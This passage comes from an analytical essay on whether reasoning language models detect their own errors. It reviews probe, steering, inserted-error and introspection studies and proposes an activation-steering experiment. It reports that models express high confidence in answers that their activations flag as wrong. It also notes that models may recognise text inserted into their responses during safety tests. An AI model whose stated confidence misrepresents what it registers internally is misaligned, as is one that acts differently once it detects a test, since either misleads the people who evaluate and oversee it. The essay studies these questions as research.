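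The comparison changes if the model's revisions depend on its own reliability. Suppose a model often makes errors when it carries digits, and rechecks those steps more than others because it has information about this weakness. It would then resemble a program with a metacognitive loop. The sceptic can point out that such programs are also classical software, but it is harder to deny that they monitor themselves, because they track their own performance and act on the result. Comparing the model with these programs would therefore give more reason to credit both with self-monitoring than to deny it to both.

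So the important difference between systems is what they monitor, and this doesn't match the division between classical and learned systems. The four queens program monitors a board, and the solvers with run-time prediction monitor the progress of a search. Meta-AQUA, which was written by hand, monitors defects in its own knowledge. A reasoning model could do any of these, and a trace in which it corrects a wrong sum doesn't show which.

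## Whether reasoning models monitor their own fallibility

A student who has just written 17 × 4 = 58 might check it because she knows she rushed. She might instead check it because 58 looks too small, which she could also have noticed in a classmate's notebook. Showing that a reasoning model monitors its own fallibility requires evidence that its revisions resemble the first kind of check.

This view requires three things to be true. The model must register that a step may be wrong. The resulting signal must cause the revision, so that the model would revise less often without it. And the signal must be about the model's own processing, not just the written text.

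*What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) sets similar conditions in a deliberately liberal definition of introspection. Under this definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. It need not recognise those states as mental, and it may learn about them by interpreting its own behaviour. A model could therefore qualify by reading its trace and inferring that it had been careless, but not by merely finding a wrong product.

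### Reading errors from a model's activations

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a signal of error with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. They had models solve 100 problems from MATH-500, recorded the activations at the last token of each solution, and trained the probe to estimate the probability that the answer was wrong:

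P(wrong | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

They measured the probe's success by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The suspicion behind OLMo-3's "wait", in Kou and colleagues' alarm test, would score about 0.82. On 200 new problems, the probe reached 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small ordinary language model, and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's traces. Models' stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

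Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in them. But a probe could score well by detecting hard problems, which models get wrong more often. To check this, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions, and the probe gave the wrong ones higher error scores on average (0.48 against 0.28).

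For the reasoning model, only 14 problems had both correct and wrong solutions, and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues report a negative effect, which would mean that wrong solutions scored slightly lower, if the sign convention is the same as for the other models. Fourteen problems are too few to show that the signal is absent, but the 0.85 could come entirely from the difficulty of the problems.

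The probe also worked at the end of the first reasoning step, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.69 for the reasoning model. A classifier given only the text of that step reached 0.59 for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers conclude that models detect their errors before any error appears in the text. But a model can't detect a mistake it hasn't made yet. The signal is closer to the forecasts that Horvitz and colleagues made from the first choice points of a solver's run. A forecast of failure could be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't identify a step that may be wrong.

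A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but the tree does not use it. The researchers fitted the probe's weights w using the correct answers, which the model did not have.

Behaviour provides better evidence that reasoning models register errors. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after an inserted arithmetic error than after the correct version of the same steps, so something in its processing must have distinguished the two. This meets the first requirement, at least for this model and this kind of error.

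### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal they had found to improve answers, but only with the ordinary models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| What the researchers did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| removed the probe's error direction from the activations | 53% | 47% to 56%, depending on strength |
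| kept the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 60% | 62% |
| asked the model to try again | 60% | 57% |
| mixed in or substituted activations from a correct solution | 65% | 0% to 52%, depending on the method |

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it indicates errors but can't correct them. This fits what the researchers could do with the signal, but it doesn't settle whether a model uses such a signal to trigger revisions. We shouldn't expect removing an error signal to correct the error. These experiments measured only accuracy, whereas a test of the trigger would strengthen the signal and count revisions.

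Another reason the retries are uninformative is that the models were poor at retrying. Accuracy rose by just one percentage point even when the researchers used the true answers to decide which solutions needed a retry.

When the probe was used to choose among 12 solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for only 62% of the problems, barely better than a single attempt. Taking the most common answer gave 75%, and at least one of the 12 was correct for 88%. A probe that was good at separating right from wrong solutions to the same problem should have done much better, so a large part of the 0.95 probably comes from separating hard problems from easy ones.

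### Recovery from an inserted error

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied four reasoning models: Qwen3-4B and three distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They had each model continue from a piece of reasoning that contained an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6, written by GPT-5. Then they checked both the conclusion of the reasoning trace and the final answer that followed it.

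On school-level word problems, the R1 distillations corrected the error within the trace in less than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, the trace ended with a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. For example, one trace from the largest distillation ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On the harder MATH-500 problems, only the final answer was right in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace more often, in 42.7% of the word problems and 81.9% of the harder ones. It recovered only in the final answer in a further 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

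Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries hidden self-correction. They considered whether the models had memorised the answers, or had ignored the trace and solved the problem afresh. The pattern persisted on new problems, when they hid the question, and when they made the answer begin with the words "Based on my thinking above". But a model might still recompute the result from numbers in the trace without detecting an error. Correction doesn't require detection. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as incorrect, but fixed 29% of them when asked to verify and correct its work.

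Silent recovery was much rarer when nobody had inserted an error. The highest rate was 1.9% of all cases, for the 8-billion-parameter distillation on word problems. The trace reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of cases, so the model recovered in about 11% of those (1.9/17.5). The equivalent figures for the two larger distillations are about 7% and 9%.

The gap between 11% and the rates for inserted errors suggests that these models are much worse at recovering from their own mistakes, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The inserted errors were simple slips, often in problems the model could solve, while a model's own wrong traces come mostly from problems that are hard for it. The 11% also leaves out mistakes that the model corrected before the trace ended, because those traces count as right.

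### Steering with a critique vector

To find out what happens inside the models during silent recovery, Phan and colleagues took 1,000 questions and ran each one with and without an inserted error. They used cases where the final answer was correct both times, although the trace with the error had reached a wrong conclusion. They averaged the activations over the words of each answer and subtracted:

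v = average of (h with error − h without error)

They call v the critique vector. They found that it makes words such as "Wait" and "however" more likely in the largest R1 distillation, and words such as "wrongly" and "Nope" more likely in Qwen3-4B. They then used it as a steering vector, adding αv to the activations while the model worked, with a positive α to strengthen the signal or a negative α to weaken it.

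On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, steering with α = 1 improved error detection by about 5 percentage points in all four models, and negative values reduced it. Steering had a larger effect on recovery. Without it, Qwen3-4B reached the correct answer in 77% of the word problems with inserted errors. This rose to nearly 90% when the researchers strengthened the signal and fell to just over 50% when they weakened it.

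This evidence for the second requirement is stronger than the evidence against it from the experiments on Qwen2.5. Phan and colleagues changed a signal in reasoning models and measured error detection. Yuan and colleagues changed a different signal in ordinary models and measured accuracy, so the two results are compatible. Ward and colleagues' steering vector produced "Wait" in a reasoning model but not in the base model whose activations it came from. This suggests that the results might differ because training on reasoning connects an existing signal to the behaviour.

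Strengthening the critique vector may work partly by lowering the threshold for reporting an error, which would explain why it sometimes made models reject correct solutions. Overall performance on ProcessBench still rose, so a lower threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether the same signal triggers written revisions in ordinary traces. Researchers could test this by weakening a candidate signal after both wrong and correct steps and measuring how well "wait" still distinguishes the two (d′). If d′ fell towards zero, the signal would be carrying information about errors to the revision. The signal would only promote revision in general if weakening it made "wait" equally rarer after both kinds of step.

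Reasoning models also resist errors well when they are not steered. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct solution, cut off the rest and had the model continue. They recorded how often the model reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School word problems | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (ordinary) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
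| Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The selection of traces differed between models, so the cells aren't strictly comparable. Reaching the right answer also doesn't show that a model detected the altered step. Jia and Mu tried to separate explicit corrections from cases where the model ignored the change, but the split depended heavily on how they prompted the language model that labelled the cases. They also trained probes on Gemma that predicted whether an error would spread, then steered with the directions the probes had found. Steering with one direction didn't turn wrong outcomes into right ones more often than chance, while steering with eight at once changed 14 of 57 cases. So a direction that predicts behaviour well may give little control over it, which is why the changes the critique vector produced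 matter.

### Doubt from outside

A model might fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't detect the mistake or because it can't respond to what it detects. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* separates these two failures by having four ordinary models state their confidence after every step of a solution. At the first wrong step, average confidence was still between 95% and 100%. When steps at the same position in a solution were compared, stated confidence distinguished wrong steps from valid ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

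The models did respond when the experimenter set a low confidence rating. Replacing the confidence after a wrong step with 10% raised the share of correct answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, compared with replacing it with 95%. But a low rating had a similar effect on sound reasoning. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to re-examine its work whenever confidence was below 50%, a rating of 10% made it reconsider in 92.3% of cases after a wrong step and in 91.7% after a correct one, so it was responding to the rating whether or not there was an error.

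Such responses help only if the doubt is accurate enough. Let g be the gain in accuracy when doubt follows a wrong step, and l the loss when it follows a correct one. Doubt then helps on average if the share of doubted steps that are really wrong is greater than

l / (g + l)

For Llama with the instruction, g was 15.9 points and l was 22.8, so at least 59% of its doubts would have to be justified. Stated confidence that is only about as accurate as guessing can't reach that rate.

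The models' stated confidence is consistent with the paper's diagnosis of a monitoring failure, but the paper allows that they might register errors without expressing them as a percentage. Yuan and colleagues found that a probe could extract much more information from Qwen2.5-3B than the model's stated confidence revealed. The paper also leaves out reasoning models, which may have learned in training to revise their work in response to internal signs of trouble without stating a number.

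### Why a critic of any text would behave the same

The evidence so far would look much the same if reasoning models were simply good critics of text. GPT-5 wrote the errors in Phan and colleagues' experiment, and the models could find them by reading. The critique vector also improved error detection on ProcessBench, where the models were checking solutions they hadn't written. A signal that helps a model find errors in such solutions may also help it check its own, but it need not carry any information about how the model works.

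A model may also find its own errors by reading what it has written. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, asked models to find the first mistake in solutions they had just produced. The models did this more accurately when they had written the solutions in separate steps rather than as continuous text. We would expect a clearer layout to help anyone checking the solution.

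More fundamentally, criticism and self-monitoring are hard to separate because a given model computes the same activations from the same preceding text, whoever wrote it. If an experimenter types "58" where the model might have produced it, the later computation is the same as if the model had sampled it. So nothing in the activations marks who wrote the text.

However, the model has some information that another reader lacks. Just before it wrote 58, its activations may have strongly favoured 68 or divided the probability among several numbers. Later steps can still use those activations through the cache of intermediate results. If the model revises more often when the probability was divided, even though the text is the same, its revisions depend on its own processing. If they depend only on what "17 × 4 = 58" means, the model is criticising the text as another reader could.

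### The same error in another speaker's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models treat an error in their own turn of a conversation and the same error in a user's message. In the simplest case, the text says that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

1 − P(correct answer | error in its own turn) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message)

A value of 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own turn, and 0 means it recovers equally well whether or not the error appears in its own turn. For 14 models without reasoning training, the average was 0.645. These models could often correct the error, but did so much less often when it appeared as their own.

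In reasoning models, the blind spot was usually small, and sometimes negative. On word problems, the R1 distillation based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered from 91.6% of errors in its own turn and 88.9% of errors in the user's message, a blind spot of −0.03. The exceptions included the 8-billion-parameter distillation, which on trivial questions recovered from 46.2% of errors in its own turn and 90.6% of those in the user's message, a blind spot of 0.49.

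Ordinary models therefore respond differently to text in their own turn. Tsui found a direction in the activations that encodes this difference, and moving the model's state towards "the user wrote this" made two ordinary models correct more errors. But Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role, because the experimenter had supplied the error in both cases. The models were responding to how the text was labelled, not how it was produced, and they were less critical of text labelled as their own.

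Reasoning training seems to remove most of this bias. Fine-tuning an ordinary Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the ordinary models by 89.3%. A model without the bias treats its own text about as critically as anyone else's. This is useful, but we would expect the same from a critic of any text. It agrees with the earlier finding in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models were no better at detecting alterations in their own traces than in other models' traces.

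Tsui also collected errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so the errors' being labeled as the model's own output explains only a few of the original failures.

### Training on inserted errors

A critic can be good at finding errors in general and still miss the ones it tends to make. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, showed this by training three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four correct steps with the following sequence:

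1. a wrong step, such as an addition with a missing carry
2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the correct step

They excluded the wrong step from the training objective, as Yang and colleagues had done with their "go back" marker. Then they cut solutions off just after an error and tested whether the model recognised it. Some errors came from the same generator as the training errors, and others were natural mistakes made by a second model trained from the same starting point, but only on correct solutions.

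| Model and task | Recognised inserted errors | Recognised the sibling's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Correction declined even where recognition was best preserved. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of the sibling's, and it repeated the original error in a quarter of its failures.

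Unrealistic artificial errors don't seem to explain the difference. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from their generator for each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, and the samples included the exact error in at least 95% of cases. They suggest that context explains it instead. The generator put errors in random places, whereas a model errs where its own processing leads it towards the wrong figure. The same tendency could lead the model to accept that figure when it checks.

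This would explain why learning to find errors in text doesn't automatically give a model a check on its own fallibility. It also somewhat supports the argument that training on a model's own attempts could shape its revisions around its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues use this argument to explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a model that way for comparison. The errors they treated as the model's "own" also came from a sibling of the tested model.

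### Access that an outside observer lacks

To show that a signal concerns a model's own processing, researchers can test whether the model does better than an outsider with the same evidence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) build this test into their definition of introspection, which requires a model to get information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a weaker standard to showing someone a thermometer reading and asking whether she has a fever. She can answer correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

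One study tested whether four models from OpenAI and Google could tell if their sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Models that had written a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and those that had written a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the setting was. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance.

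Temperature is an especially hard test, however. The sampling procedure applies it after the network has computed its output, so the setting affects the activations only through the words already sampled. A model's uncertainty about 17 × 4 arises within the network, so a model that fails the temperature test may still have access to that uncertainty.

Other studies differ in their findings. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same facts about that behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models without such training and found that they failed to introspect about their linguistic knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

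*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment to what the third requirement needs. Researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's response, and in the next turn the model disowned the word as an accident. But if they added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intended. The text was the same both times, so a critic that went only by the words could not have told the two cases apart. The difference came from the model's earlier internal state.

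The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. The paper describes such abilities as highly unreliable, and in a related test these two models detected only about 20% of the time a concept that researchers had added to their activations. The paper requires that an internal state's influence on a report not pass through the model's written output, and the "bread" experiment meets this condition. But it doesn't show directly that the models represent their own states as states, since they may only check whether a word fits with what was active earlier. And the models were asked whether they had meant to say something, not whether a step in their reasoning was wrong.

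The experiment also makes the studies that insert errors harder to interpret. If a model can tell that a word in its response doesn't match its earlier state, it might react to an inserted error because of that mismatch rather than because the error is false. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues raise a similar concern in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* about safety tests, many of which insert text the model didn't write into its responses.

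### An experiment on the model's own processing

There is some evidence that OLMo-3 meets the first requirement and that the R1 distillations and Qwen3-4B meet the second, but only for simple inserted errors. The only evidence so far for the third is a related ability in the Claude models. Researchers could test whether the third requirement holds for revisions by adapting the "bread" experiment to arithmetic.

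Researchers would need an open reasoning model so that they could change its activations. They would record its activations just before it writes the result of a multiplication, both for products it always gets right and for products on which its answers vary. The difference between the two averages would give a direction for an unsettled state. They would then take a trace containing a correct line, such as "17 × 4 = 68", and add this direction just before the result, without changing the text. Because the line is correct, the model could not find an error by reading it. They would also have to check that the change made the model less settled without making it favour a particular wrong answer.

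The measure would be how much more often the model goes back to check the line:

E = P(recheck | unsettled) − P(recheck | settled)

They would measure E once with the line in the model's own trace and once with the same line in a solution the user supplied. The model's state just before the result normally produces the figure in its own trace, while someone else produced the figure in the user's solution. Comparing the two values of E, instead of the overall rates of rechecking, would keep the bias that Tsui found from determining the outcome.

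| What drives the revisions | E in the model's own trace | E in the user's solution |
|---|---|---|
| the text alone | about zero | about zero |
| a sense that the sum is hard | positive | equally positive |
| tracking of how the model produced the line | positive | clearly smaller |

An equal effect in both places would be the hardest to interpret. The model could be registering that it is unsure, or only that the sum is difficult. Perner raised a similar objection about animals that skip hard trials. The researchers should also repeat the test with random directions of the same size, because Ward and colleagues found that random noise alone produced some extra revisions.

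Even the pattern in the last row would show only that the model responds to its current state. To test whether it also tracks where it tends to go wrong, researchers could train it to make frequent errors when carrying digits, without training it to check those steps. They could then let it practise on problems with only the correct final answer as feedback. If it began to recheck its own carrying more often, but checked carrying in other people's solutions no more often than before, it would be using information about its own reliability.
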